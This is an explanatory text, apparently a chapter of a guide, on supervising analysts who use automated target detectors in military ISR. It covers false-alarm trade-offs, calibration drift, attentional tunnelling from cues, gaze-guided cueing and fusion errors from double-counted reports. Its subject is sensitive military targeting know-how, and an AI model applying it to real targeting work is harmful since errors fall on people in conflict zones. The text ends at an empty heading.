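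Early results roughly fitted this. In a 2006 experiment by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, pilots flew a simulated drone and looked for targets while an alarm helped them watch the aircraft's gauges. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reports that pilots monitored the gauges less well when the alarm was prone to false alerts, and did worse on their other tasks when it was prone to misses. Pilots who expected misses were presumably watching the gauges themselves.

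Dixon, Wickens and McCarley then ran a more sensitive test, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published the following year. Thirty-two students kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in half the trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. Over 80 trials, one imperfect aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

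As predicted, students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge more and steered worse, but when the alarm sounded they responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid (a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03).

This group's aid never missed a failure, so they could safely ignore the gauge while the alarm was silent. Surprisingly, they still steered worse than the unaided group during those periods, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms had damaged their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lead people to see the aid as generally unreliable.

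*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) weakens the noticeability explanation, using a task closer to an image analyst's. Sixty students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", then had two seconds to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. Feedback after every trial made both kinds of error equally noticeable. When the accuracy of the green cues fell from 95% to 75%, compliance with red cues didn't change significantly. When the accuracy of the red cues fell from 95% to 75%, reliance on green cues disappeared, although the green cues were still right 90% of the time. The students also did worse than they would have by always following the cues.

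Other experiments support accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), gave student pilots a collision alert that was right about 75% of the time. With four false alarms per miss instead of equal numbers of each, the pilots complied less with the alert but detected conflicts better and flew better. A 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler reviews, found that people were more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. Reliance fell as much when the accuracy of silence dropped from 98% to 93% as compliance did when the accuracy of alarms dropped from 90% to 70%.

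These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the share of genuine alerts differed. In the Dixon experiment, only 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were genuine, and it gave a false alarm on 80% of the trials with no failure. With Wickens and Colcombe's false-alarm-prone setting, about 72% of alerts were genuine. Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies found that people switch from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them when roughly 70% of alarms are right, though only three of the articles had data on checking. A moderate number of false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for fewer misses, but a large number makes people slow and distrustful.

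An analyst who has the image in front of her can check a cue instead of ignoring it. In a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues, also covered in Schuler's review, people often ignored alarms that were mostly false if they couldn't verify them. When they could, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other task got harder. A threshold that works on a quiet night may therefore fail during an offensive, when the analyst also has many chat requests to handle.

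In several of these studies, about half the trials contained real objects, and even Manzey's team didn't test alarms that were right less than 10% of the time. None of this work directly shows what happens when only 4% of cues are right, as at the low threshold in the tile example. The studies still suggest that each extra false alarm does more harm than the 20 seconds lost checking it, because it also slows the response to the next true cue. Both F in the formula and the threshold should therefore be higher.

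### Is there a minimum useful reliability?

Designers often cite 70% accuracy as the point below which an aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons between people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid helped significantly, hurt significantly or made no clear difference, and plotted the scores against the percentage of cases the aid got right. The fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

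*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured how large each effect was instead of whether it was significant. The line crossed at 65%, but this is weak confirmation of the earlier result because the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm from the aid, and both came from the same research group. One of them was the gauge experiment with 32 false alarms. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

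The 70% figure is therefore weak even for the kind of laboratory task it comes from. For a detector that searches for rare objects, it is close to meaningless, because the percentage correct depends on how many easy empty cases the tester counts. Rein and colleagues found this with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of coming conflicts. The tool was well above the crossing point when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that were never going to conflict, but fell below even 39% when they left out all such correct rejections. In the tile example, the detector with the low threshold is 98% correct if all empty tiles count, but only 4% correct (nine cases out of about 210) if correct rejections are left out.

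A supervisor would learn more from the hit rate and the share of cues that are correct, both measured in the conditions where the team works. Rein and colleagues also looked for a minimum value for that share but didn't find one in the studies.

### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Project Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report of earlier Pentagon tests. According to Military Times, which repeated the figures in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also summarizes the Bloomberg report, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that desert scenes were overrepresented in the training data.

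These figures are too old to quote as the accuracy of the models Maven runs today. They are also hard to interpret because neither summary gives a false-alarm rate or a threshold. If 60% is a hit rate, the gap between the software and the analysts could come from a cautious threshold as easily as from a poor detector. The detector in the tile example also finds 60% of launchers at its high threshold, and it would find 84% if the team accepted about ten times as many false alarms. The analysts may have raised more or fewer false alarms than the software.

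The fall to under 30% is more useful to a supervisor. A single average does not show it. A team that sets its threshold on clear days will use the same threshold in fog.

### When the scores stop meaning what they did

A detector's score often looks like a probability, and people read it as one. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the detector is right, so that about 90% of the items scoring 90% are labeled correctly. A detector that was calibrated in testing can lose that calibration in the field.

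A change in the base rate alone can make a detector's calibration wrong. Suppose engineers calibrated a detector on a test set in which half the tiles contained launchers. In that set, a score of 90% meant odds of 9 to 1 that the launcher was real. In the field, where one tile in 1,000 has a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The detector still distinguishes launchers from other objects as well as before, and an engineer who knows the new base rate can correct the scores with simple arithmetic. In war, however, the team usually does not know the base rate, because the number of launchers in an area is part of what it is trying to find out.

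Changes in how things look are harder to correct. Snow, a lower camera angle, a different sensor or a new kind of netting can move either bell curve while the threshold stays where it was. At the high threshold from the tile example, if unfamiliar ground raises the scores of empty tiles by one standard deviation, false cues rise from about ten a day to more than 180, which analysts will quickly notice. If camouflage lowers the launchers' scores by the same amount, the hit rate drops from 60% to 23%, but the total number of cues only falls from 16 a day to about 12, which analysts could mistake for a slightly quieter day.

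Camouflage is common enough for this to matter. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. He thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets in the open. His figure is a practitioner's estimate for drones on the Ukrainian front, not for Maven.

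A good inflatable decoy launcher scores about as high as a real one, so raising the threshold removes real launchers along with the decoys. If the enemy puts out three decoys for each launcher, a detector that recognises the shape perfectly will still be wrong in three cues out of four. If the real launcher is under netting, it may well score lower than its decoys. Telling them apart requires evidence the decoy doesn't imitate, such as engine heat or tracks in the mud.

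Scores can also be badly wrong even when the enemy does nothing to distort them. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, said in 2021 that an experimental targeting aid had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. He blamed the training data. A strict threshold would not filter out such errors, because they score as high as correct answers.

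To check calibration, a team can group recent cues by score and compare each group's average score with the share that turned out to be real. With 100 checked cues scored at about 90%, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. At 16 cues a day, collecting 100 takes about a week even if all of them score that high. The verdicts on whether cues were real have to come from better evidence than the analyst's first look, since an analyst who tends to accept the detector's labels will make it seem well calibrated. To find launchers that now score below the threshold, the team also needs to check a random sample of unflagged tiles, as in a filter audit. It has to repeat both checks when conditions change.

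## What a cue does to visual search

People see fine detail only in a patch about two degrees wide, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. An analyst searches an image by moving her eyes from place to place about three times a second. Without a cue, she chooses where to look next based on what stands out and what she knows about launchers (crews park them near roads, and under trees if they can). A bright box stands out more than almost anything else in the picture, so she usually looks there first and finds the object inside it sooner. She may also become less likely to find objects outside the box, which a test that scores only the boxed objects can't detect.

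### Fewer places to look

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched a room of 48 objects for one they had just viewed. They searched either unaided or with an arrow, a small map or an icon displayed in a headset as a cue.

A person who checks N objects one at a time, in no particular order, and stops at the target will check (N + 1)/2 of them on average. For 48 objects that is 24.5 checks, or about 12 seconds at half a second each. A correct cue reduces this to one check. If the cue is wrong a quarter of the time, the person makes one check on three trials out of four and about 25 on the fourth, an average of seven. Even a cue this unreliable therefore saves most of the search time, provided the person notices when it is wrong. Real savings are smaller because people also need time to turn their heads and decide. Warden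 and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a perfect cue cut search time from 10 seconds to 5.

By the same arithmetic, someone checking objects in random order has an even chance of coming across any other particular object before she reaches the target. With a correct cue she goes straight to the target, and if she then opens the next image, she has looked at nothing else. She would therefore find fewer unexpected objects even if the box had no effect on her ability to pay attention.

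She can accept weaker evidence inside a box, but outside the boxes she should require stronger evidence than she would without the detector. In the earlier example of ten launchers in 10,000 tiles, the detector at its low threshold leaves one launcher among 9,791 unboxed tiles. The chance that an unboxed tile contains a launcher is about 0.01%, a tenth of what it was before the detector ran, so she should require roughly ten times stronger evidence. At the high threshold the chance is 0.04%, and the evidence needs to be only two and a half times stronger.

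Analysts can therefore sensibly pay less attention to the unboxed area, but only when searching for the kinds of object the detector is trained to detect. If engineers trained it only on launchers, the absence of a box is no evidence about whether a bridging unit or a column of refugees is present. An analyst who glances at an unboxed field and moves on is treating the lack of a launcher detection as evidence that the field contains nothing else of interest.

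### The nuclear device beside the tank

The classic demonstration is Yeh, Wickens and Seagull's *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), a study for the US Army. Sixteen people, half of them civilians and half soldiers or cadet trainers, sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls. Through special glasses they saw green symbols over the terrain, as they would on a helmet display. They looked for camouflaged objects, said whether tanks and soldiers were friend or foe, and reported each object's compass direction. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever a bar in the corner of the display grew past a mark.

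A cue was an arrow that pointed towards an object and turned into a lock-on symbol once the object came into view. The cues were never wrong. Participants knew that a nuclear device might occasionally appear, that it took priority over everything else and that no cue would point to it. The experimenters gave the device higher contrast with the background than the other objects had and always placed it within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier.

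| Object | Share of targets | Cue | How often participants found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 30% | Always | Nearly always |
| Soldier | 30% | Never | Nearly always |
| Land mine | 30% | Half the time | About equally often with and without a cue |
| Nuclear device | 10% | Never | 72% beside a soldier, 53% beside a cued tank |

The mines give the fairest measure of the cue's benefit because the same object appeared with and without a cue. Because participants could search for as long as they liked, the cue helped them find mines much faster but no more often. The drawback was that they missed the device 47% of the time beside a cued tank, compared with 28% beside an uncued soldier. Military and civilian participants showed the same pattern.

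Researchers call this attentional narrowing, or tunnelling, though the experiment doesn't fully separate it from the simpler loss described above. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so anyone who followed the arrow and reported the tank could not then report the device. Participants also took longer to find uncued soldiers, so they had more time to come across a device nearby. When they did find the device beside a tank, they found it slightly sooner than they usually found tanks. This is consistent with participants reporting whichever object they found first, with the arrow helping them find the tank sooner.

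A supervisor needs a different remedy for each explanation. If the analyst misses things because she stops early, a rule that she must scan the rest of the frame before moving on should recover many of them. If the cue makes her see less of what is in front of her, the same rule will recover fewer, and the designer has to make the cue hold less of her attention. Yeh and colleagues noted that participants sometimes failed to detect a target that passed through their field of view.

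Cues that never err are also a special case. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) gave a similar search for camouflaged targets to 16 military personnel, half of whom steered through the terrain themselves. The cues were right either every time or 75% of the time. The less reliable cues helped participants less with the cued targets, but participants found more of the unexpected targets beside them. This result implies that the narrowing of search may get worse as detectors improve, and that an old test with a poor detector may understate the problem with a good one.

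*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet display with a handheld screen, varying how precisely the cue located the target and how cluttered the display was. A cue laid over the scene means the viewer doesn't have to look away to another screen, but it covers part of the area being searched. An earlier conference paper on this work, *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), reported that cueing helped overall, with slight decrements.

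Newer headsets have not removed the effect, although the evidence for it is weaker than the classic result would suggest. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments, on a desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. Cues made search more efficient, but people tended to follow them even when they were wrong, slightly more so when two cues appeared together instead of one. There was only a trend towards more misses of the uncued, high-priority object. Public experiments that pair operators with the detectors militaries use in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so any estimate of the effect's size for an analyst using such a system is a guess.

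### When the box is on the wrong thing

Wrong boxes, like other false alarms, can lead operators to ignore the aid. Wickens and Colcombe cite research on target search by Maltz and Shinar (2003) for this point. How bad the cues must be before this happens depends on the images and on how well people search without help.

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports a US Air Force experiment with a task very close to the launcher search. Twelve observers saw 180 radar images twice, once plain and once with four cue boxes. They had to mark the Scud missile launcher and rate their confidence. Every image contained a launcher and two support vehicles. A pixel covered about 1.2 metres, so the launcher was about 11 pixels long.

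Overall, the boxes made observers more confident but not more accurate or faster. This is a problem for oversight because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask for a second look. Performance also varied widely with what the boxes marked. When all four boxes were false alarms, observers did worse than with no boxes. They did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles, even though at most one of those vehicles could be the launcher. The vehicles were generally parked within about 45 metres of each other, so a box on a truck may have drawn the observer's eyes to the right part of the image.

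Trees and scrub made the task harder by every measure. See and colleagues suggest that a reliable cue may help most in such clutter, where unaided observers struggle. But a detector may also perform poorly there, so its boxes could be worst in the images where an analyst most needs help.

See and colleagues also describe a 1986 study by Jauer and others that varied the number of false boxes. Unaided operators picked the right target with a probability of 0.67. They did no better with an aid that produced three false alarms per image, but the probability rose to 0.90 with one false alarm and 0.93 with none. The 1997 result fits this pattern. Each image had four boxes and one launcher, so at least three boxes were false, and accuracy didn't improve. Two old radar studies can't set a limit for today's imagery, but they suggest counting false boxes per image as well as per shift.

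*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), a US Army study in which people searched for vehicles, found that false marks hurt performance more than missing marks did. It also found that users may not notice when their own performance declines. This finding and the Air Force observers' misplaced confidence are good reasons not to rely on a satisfaction survey when deciding whether cues are helping.

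### Guidance that follows the commander's eyes

A box on a target appears whether or not the analyst has already seen the target. A newer approach tracks the analyst's eyes and adds a cue only when she seems to have missed something. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in officer training, who played the commander of a convoy crossing hostile territory. Three simulated drone operators scanned for missile sites, and the commander could hold the convoy, reroute it or move the drones.

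An eye tracker in front of the main map recorded where the student was looking 60 times a second, to within 0.3 degrees, or about a centimetre at two metres. Before each trial, the student looked at nine known points so that the software could match eye positions to places on the screen. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the software waited three seconds and showed a cue only if the student's gaze had not reached the relevant area by then. The cue was a warning message, a colour change or a blinking red box.

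Each student did one trial with the guidance and one without, and the order varied between students. Twice per trial, the experimenters took the student away to do another task. A score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), completion time (35%) and reporting of late strikes (15%). Students scored significantly higher with the guidance, but the gain appeared only among those who did the unguided trial first. Those who had the guidance first scored about the same in both trials.

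Jei and colleagues suggest that the guidance helps most once people have some experience, but a simple practice effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose the guidance adds D points and having already done one trial adds P. Students who had the guidance second would score D + P higher with it than without it, and those who had it first would score D − P higher. The second difference will be near zero if D and P are about equal. The average over both orders is D, so on this reading the benefit is real but modest, and it isn't confined to experienced users.

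The results on other measures were weaker. After an interruption, students took a median of 7 seconds to make a complex decision with the guidance and 11 seconds without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With the guidance, they did spend less time looking at the convoy's health bar, a median of 13 seconds against 19, though perhaps only because the convoy was in less trouble.

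Of the 25 students, 88% said they had not noticed the cues, which is hard to interpret when the cue is a blinking red box. Some may have read the warnings and taken them for an ordinary part of the display. Three students, or 12% of the group, described in interviews how the messages had helped them plan, so they may have been the only ones who noticed.

The study also has limits that matter for ISR. It used students at one university, its score is not a validated measure of human performance, and tracker calibration failed for two students' guided trials. The tracker covered only the main map, so a cue there did not help someone looking at another display. It measured where students looked, not what they noticed, so a student who looked at a change without registering it got no cue. Most importantly, the simulation had an exact record of when a drone was lost, whereas a real detector would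 sometimes be wrong and direct the commander's eyes to something irrelevant, such as a barn.

### Should an operator know that software is guiding her?

There is a reasonable case for guidance that people don't notice. Loud alerts annoy operators and distract them from other work, but the students in this study reported no irritation. Drawing a commander's attention to a dead radio link she has overlooked also seems to strengthen her oversight, since she still decides what to do.

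But an analyst can't allow for guidance she is unaware of. If she knows that software drew a box, she can ask how often its boxes are wrong. If her eyes drift to one vehicle out of twelve, she will probably think she picked it out herself and treat her choice as independent support for the detector. A reviewer would then count the same evidence twice. She also wouldn't notice when the guidance stopped working, for instance after the tracker lost its calibration, although by then she might depend on it.

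On balance, gaze guidance is acceptable if it is unobtrusive and operators know about it. The team can brief operators on what triggers it, keep a small indicator on the screen to show that the tracker is working, and log each cue and where the operator was looking. The log would let an investigator see whether the operator found the launcher before or after the software directed her to it. Guidance towards a known change, such as a lost link, needs less caution than guidance towards a possible target, where the cue may reflect a judgement that the operator is supposed to make.

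### The form of the cue

Designers can draw the same hard-edged box around every detection or vary the strength of the mark with the detector's score, so that a doubtful detection gets only a faint tint. A box is equally easy to find whether it is right or wrong. Warden and colleagues found that the more realistic cue, which appeared in place in the scene, helped more when it was correct but might do more harm on the rare occasions when it was wrong. However, in *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*, Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard had 28 people look for targets on a simulated bridge from a drone's viewpoint. They found a difference between cued and uncued trials but none between four types of cue.

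There is little direct evidence on shading that varies with the score. In principle, it should draw the eyes less strongly to weak detections. It adds no time when the scores are sound, but it will mislead if they are poorly calibrated.

The position of the mark matters too. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, participants detected objects no faster with a lock-on symbol drawn over the object than with one at a fixed place on the display. With the overlaid symbol, they identified friend and foe less accurately, and the military participants took 0.6 seconds longer. The cause wasn't clear, though a symbol on top of a small object could hide the details that identify it. The delay would add only two minutes over 200 cues, so the loss of accuracy is the bigger concern. However, participants who used the overlaid display found somewhat more of the nuclear devices. A thin outline that the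 analyst can hide with a key would keep the mark on the object and still let the analyst see all of it.

### Cues at once or after a first look

Showing cues immediately is the fastest option. In live video it is often the only practical one, because a vehicle may leave the frame while the analyst searches unaided. With stored images, the software can withhold the cues until she has searched and recorded what she found. She then forms her first judgement independently, having looked at parts of the image that no cue would have led her to.

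A first look at every image would add about 33 minutes to a shift of 200 images, assuming 10 seconds per image. Participants in the 1998 experiment took about 5 to 15 seconds to find an object. A team could limit the first look to a random tenth of the images, which would take about three minutes, or to images from the river crossing.

The first look also gives an estimate of how many vehicles both the analyst and the detector missed. Suppose she marks 20 vehicles unaided, the detector marks 24, and 16 vehicles are marked by both. She found 16 of the detector's 24, or two-thirds. If her 20 are also two-thirds of all the vehicles, there are about 30 in total. She and the detector found 28 between them, which leaves about two that neither found. The calculation assumes that all the marks are correct and that her misses are unrelated to the detector's. If camouflage hides some vehicles from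 both, the true number missed will be higher.

Waiting to see where the analyst looks, as in the convoy study, is a compromise. The software could hold back each box for three seconds and draw it only if she had not looked at that spot. This would delay each cue by at most three seconds, but every workstation would need a well-calibrated eye tracker, and she would get no box on a launcher she had looked at and mistaken for a tanker.

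### How many cues to show

Cues can work better when they mark fewer items, provided those items are the relevant ones. Jei and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Frame and others that compared two aids for understanding scenes in military intelligence. One highlighted every person and vehicle. The other highlighted only the most relevant elements, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People who used the second aid identified more of what mattered. However, someone has to work out what is relevant first, which is much harder for a new area than for a prepared scene.

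Little is known about how many cues a screen should show at once. NUI Lab's *AR visual search and cognitive load* describes work for the US Navy on how the density and placement of cues affect search time and errors, but the paper is still in preparation. In the meantime, many designers will want to let analysts set the number of cues with a slider. Moving the slider takes a second or two, but each extra box takes about 20 seconds to check at the rate assumed earlier, so ten more boxes add over three minutes.

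A slider lets an analyst clear the screen when she is busy and bring back weak detections when she has time. It also effectively changes the detector's threshold, so two analysts with different settings will see different detections on the same riverbank. Since people are poor judges of whether cues are helping them, the supervisor should choose the starting value from measured performance and set a minimum for the most dangerous objects. The screen should show how many detections the current setting hides, and the log should record the setting with each report, so that a later reader knows whether "nothing found" meant that the area was empty or that the slider was turned down.

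## Fusing sources into one picture

A detection that an analyst has confirmed is still only one report. Fusion software combines it with radar images, intercepted signals, older reports and database entries, and draws one symbol on the map for each object it estimates is there. The symbol may look the same however good the estimate is. The fused estimate is better than any single source when the sources are current and independent, but it can be worse than one fresh photograph when they are copies of one another or years out of date.

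### From separate reports to one symbol

The Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Defense Department body, produced the standard definition of fusion and a model of it with numbered levels. The definition, which *Smart Technologies* quotes, covers software that detects objects, works out which reports belong together and merges them into estimates, using data from one or more sources.

The software first has to align the reports in time and place. Suppose a radar satellite images the far bank of the river at 10:00 and a drone films it at 10:20. A truck driving at 30 km/h could have covered 10 km in between, so the software has to project its position forward from the older report and widen the uncertainty. A four-second error in the drone's clock would also misplace the truck by about 33 metres.

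Next, the software decides which reports concern the same object. Suppose the drone's position fix has a typical error of 30 metres in each direction and the radar's has 40. Two fixes on the same vehicle should differ by about √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres in each direction. A common cut-off is 2.45 times that figure, or 122.5 metres, which keeps 95% of true pairs. The software would therefore narrowly accept two fixes 120 metres apart as one vehicle. It would also accept many pairs of fixes on two launchers parked 100 metres apart, and the map would show one launcher where there are two.

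To estimate the position, the software gives more weight to the more precise fix (here 64% for the drone and 36% for the radar). The fused position has a typical error of 24 metres, compared with 30 for the drone and 40 for the radar. The formula for that error uses only the drone and radar errors, so it gives 24 metres whether the two fixes were 5 metres apart or 120. The number on the screen therefore doesn't show how well the sources agreed.

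The last step is to assess what the objects are doing. A launcher, a radar and a command truck within a kilometre of one another probably form a battery that is ready to fire.

In *Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model*, Steinberg and Bowman name levels 0 to 4 of the model and treat level 5 as an extension.

| Level | Name | At the river | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signal or feature assessment | Radar echoes become a possible vehicle | Noise passes for a vehicle |
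| 1 | Entity assessment | Several reports become one launcher with a position | Two launchers merge into one |
| 2 | Situation assessment | Launcher, radar and truck become a battery | A decoy radar completes a battery that isn't there |
| 3 | Impact assessment | The battery could cover the crossing by tomorrow night | The enemy has other plans |
| 4 | Process assessment | The system sends the drone for a better look | The drone looks where the data are already good |
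| 5 | User refinement | The analyst corrects an identity or asks what lies behind it | Her correction stays in her own notes |

Alignment, association and estimation mostly belong to level 1. Steinberg notes in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that level 3 was originally called threat assessment. Level 5 covers both the analyst's control of the system and the changes in her understanding, which earlier versions of the model left out.

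Fusion level numbers vary in meaning between naming schemes. *Reclassifying Fusion*, a critical preprint, counts at least ten schemes in use at the same time, so "level 2" can mean situation assessment in one and a way of combining image features in another. A team that buys "level 2 fusion" should ask the supplier to describe the function.

### Adding up evidence about identity

For identity, fusion software commonly relies on Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

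odds after the reports = odds before × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2

Suppose 2% of the vehicles in an area are hostile, so the odds that any one of them is hostile are 1 to 49. Two independent reports each identify the same vehicle as hostile, and each report is ten times more likely if the vehicle is hostile than if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 10). Multiplying the odds by 10 for each report gives 100 to 49, a probability of about 67%.

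If the second report merely repeats the first, it adds no evidence. Once the first report exists, the copy will appear whether or not the vehicle is hostile, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. Software that treats the copy as independent evidence shows 67%, and counting another copy the same way raises that to 95%.

The rule therefore holds only if the second ratio measures what the second report adds once the first is known. A team often can't be sure whether the second report is a copy of the first. Suppose each source labels 80% of hostile vehicles and 8% of harmless ones as hostile, which gives the ratio of ten. The value of the second report then depends on the chance that it is a copy.

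| Chance that report 2 copies report 1 | Likelihood ratio of report 2 | Probability that the vehicle is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 49% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 25% |
| 100% | 1 | 17% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the second report was copied from the first is enough to change the assessment of a vehicle from probably hostile to equally likely to be hostile or harmless. Most of a second report's value comes from its independence, so a small doubt about that independence removes much of the value.

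### How reports come to share an ancestor

Outright copying is the simplest case. A scout reports a launcher, the brigade puts it in a summary, and division sends the summary back down with a new date and a new sender. In a network, the same report can circulate repeatedly. Suppose two headquarters hold the scout's estimate of the launcher's position, with an error of 100 metres, and each treats the other's message as new evidence. Both will believe the error is 71 metres after one exchange, 18 metres after five and about 3 metres after ten, although nobody has looked at the launcher again. *State Estimation (2026)* shows that the stated uncertainty in such a loop shrinks towards zero, and compares this to how a rumour becomes "true" in society.

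Sources can also share errors in ways that are harder to see. Two analysts who write separate reports on the same photograph will both fall for the same decoy. If one detection model labels both drone video and satellite images, and it tends to mislabel water tankers as launchers, the error appears in both. An analyst who reads "barracks" in the database before she opens the picture is more likely to see barracks in it. Her note then seems to confirm the database entry, though it may be partly based on it.

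Language models that merge written reports have a similar problem, because a restated fact does not look like a copy of the original. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion (2026)* is one of a few papers on this problem from late 2026.

### Tracing the ancestor, or allowing for it

With full provenance, the software can remove the shared part exactly. If two headquarters each hold odds for the same vehicle, the fused odds are

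odds of A × odds of B ÷ odds from what they share

Suppose both stand at odds of 10 to 49. If they share only the 2% starting estimate, which is odds of 1 to 49, the combined odds are 10/49 × 10/49 ÷ 1/49, or 100 to 49, a probability of 67%. If they also share the scout's report, the divisor is 10/49 and the probability stays at 17%.

The formula is simple but hard to apply because of the records it requires. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations (2019)* explains that the software needs the pedigree of each item a node has ever sent or received. Messages that arrive by several routes make this harder, and *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning (2020)* describes tracking and removing shared information as computationally heavy. In ISR, one partner may also refuse to tell another where a report came from. A code number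 that identifies the original source without naming it would be enough to prevent double counting, although even that can reveal how few sources there are.

When nobody knows what the sources share, conservative methods give up some precision to avoid false confidence. Covariance intersection does this for positions. If P_A and P_B are the covariance matrices of two estimates (tables of their squared errors in each direction and of how those errors move together), it computes

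P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹

for a weight ω between 0 and 1. The inverse of P measures information, so the method takes a weighted average of the two sources' information where ordinary fusion would take the sum.

When two fixes each have an error of 100 metres in every direction, ordinary fusion gives an estimated error of 71 metres, while covariance intersection leaves it at 100. Covariance intersection helps more when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 20 metres east–west but only 200 north–south, and the other is the reverse. Ordinary fusion gives an estimated error of about 20 metres in both directions, and covariance intersection, with equal weights, gives 28. That is still far better overall than either sensor alone, and the estimate holds however closely the sensors' errors are correlated, provided neither sensor's own error is understated.

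A similar method for identity averages the logarithms of the odds. If two reports each give a vehicle's identity a probability of 17%, the combined probability is also 17%, which is right if one report is a copy of the other. If the reports are independent, the team sees 17% when it could have had 67%. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics (2026)* argues that this gap, which comes from not knowing the correlation, is a reason to measure it.

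*Epistemic Sybil Resistance (2026)* bases the choice of fusion method on what is known about how the sources are connected. Reports known to be independent can count in full, those with a known connection need a model of it, and those with an unknown connection need a conservative method. Even partial provenance helps, because a team that knows only that two reports came from different sensors can rule out the worst case. But if independent sources get more weight, an enemy can exploit that by feeding the same false story to two informants who have never met.

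*Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes linear fusion with no knowledge of the correlation between estimates as a mature field, and fusion with partial knowledge as still under active research. A supervisor can therefore reasonably expect a supplier to offer a conservative mode for fusing positions.

She can also check the data for hidden sharing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy (2026)* recommends comparing a system's actual errors with its stated errors, and treating lasting differences as a sign of an overlooked correlation or timing fault. In the earlier example, the gap between the drone's fix and the radar's was 2.4 times its expected size. The square of that ratio should average 2 over many pairs on a flat map. A much higher average means that the stated errors are too small or a clock is wrong, while a much lower one means that the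 sources agree more closely than their stated errors predict. Independent fixes with errors of 30 and 40 metres would fall within 5 metres of each other only about once in 200 pairs, so a run of such matches suggests that one feed is copying the other.

### What a clean icon leaves out

An analyst who sees a red symbol labelled "launcher" usually can't tell how old the information is, whether the sources agreed or which sources provided no data.

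The age of a record can be measured from when the picture was taken, when someone interpreted it, or when someone last edited the database entry. A display that shows "updated 3 days ago" can be accurate but badly misleading, because the picture may be years old. Parts of one record also go out of date at different rates. If a battery moves every 12 hours on average, at random times, the chance that it is still in place after six hours is about 61%. The identification of the vehicle as a launcher stays valid much longer.

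When software averages estimates from different sensors, it hides disagreement between them. A 50% estimate that a vehicle is a launcher can mean that two sensors produced blurred images, or that one produced a clear image of a launcher and the other a clear image of a tanker. In the first case the team needs a better image, but in the second it needs to find out whether one sensor is wrong or the two were looking at different vehicles.

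Missing sources are the hardest to show because there is no report to display. As with an empty patch of map, the absence of a hostile report is evidence only if a sensor looked. Suppose a drone looks at the vehicle with a 67% probability of being hostile and reports an ordinary truck. If the drone recognises 80% of hostile vehicles and mistakes 10% of harmless ones for hostile, its report should lower that probability to 31%. Many systems pass on only detections, though, so their symbol would stay at 67%.

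An icon that displayed all of this would be unreadable on a map of a whole country. It can at least show the date of the oldest observation its identification depends on and the number of separate original sources, and users can click on it to see the rest.

### What pilots did with fused images

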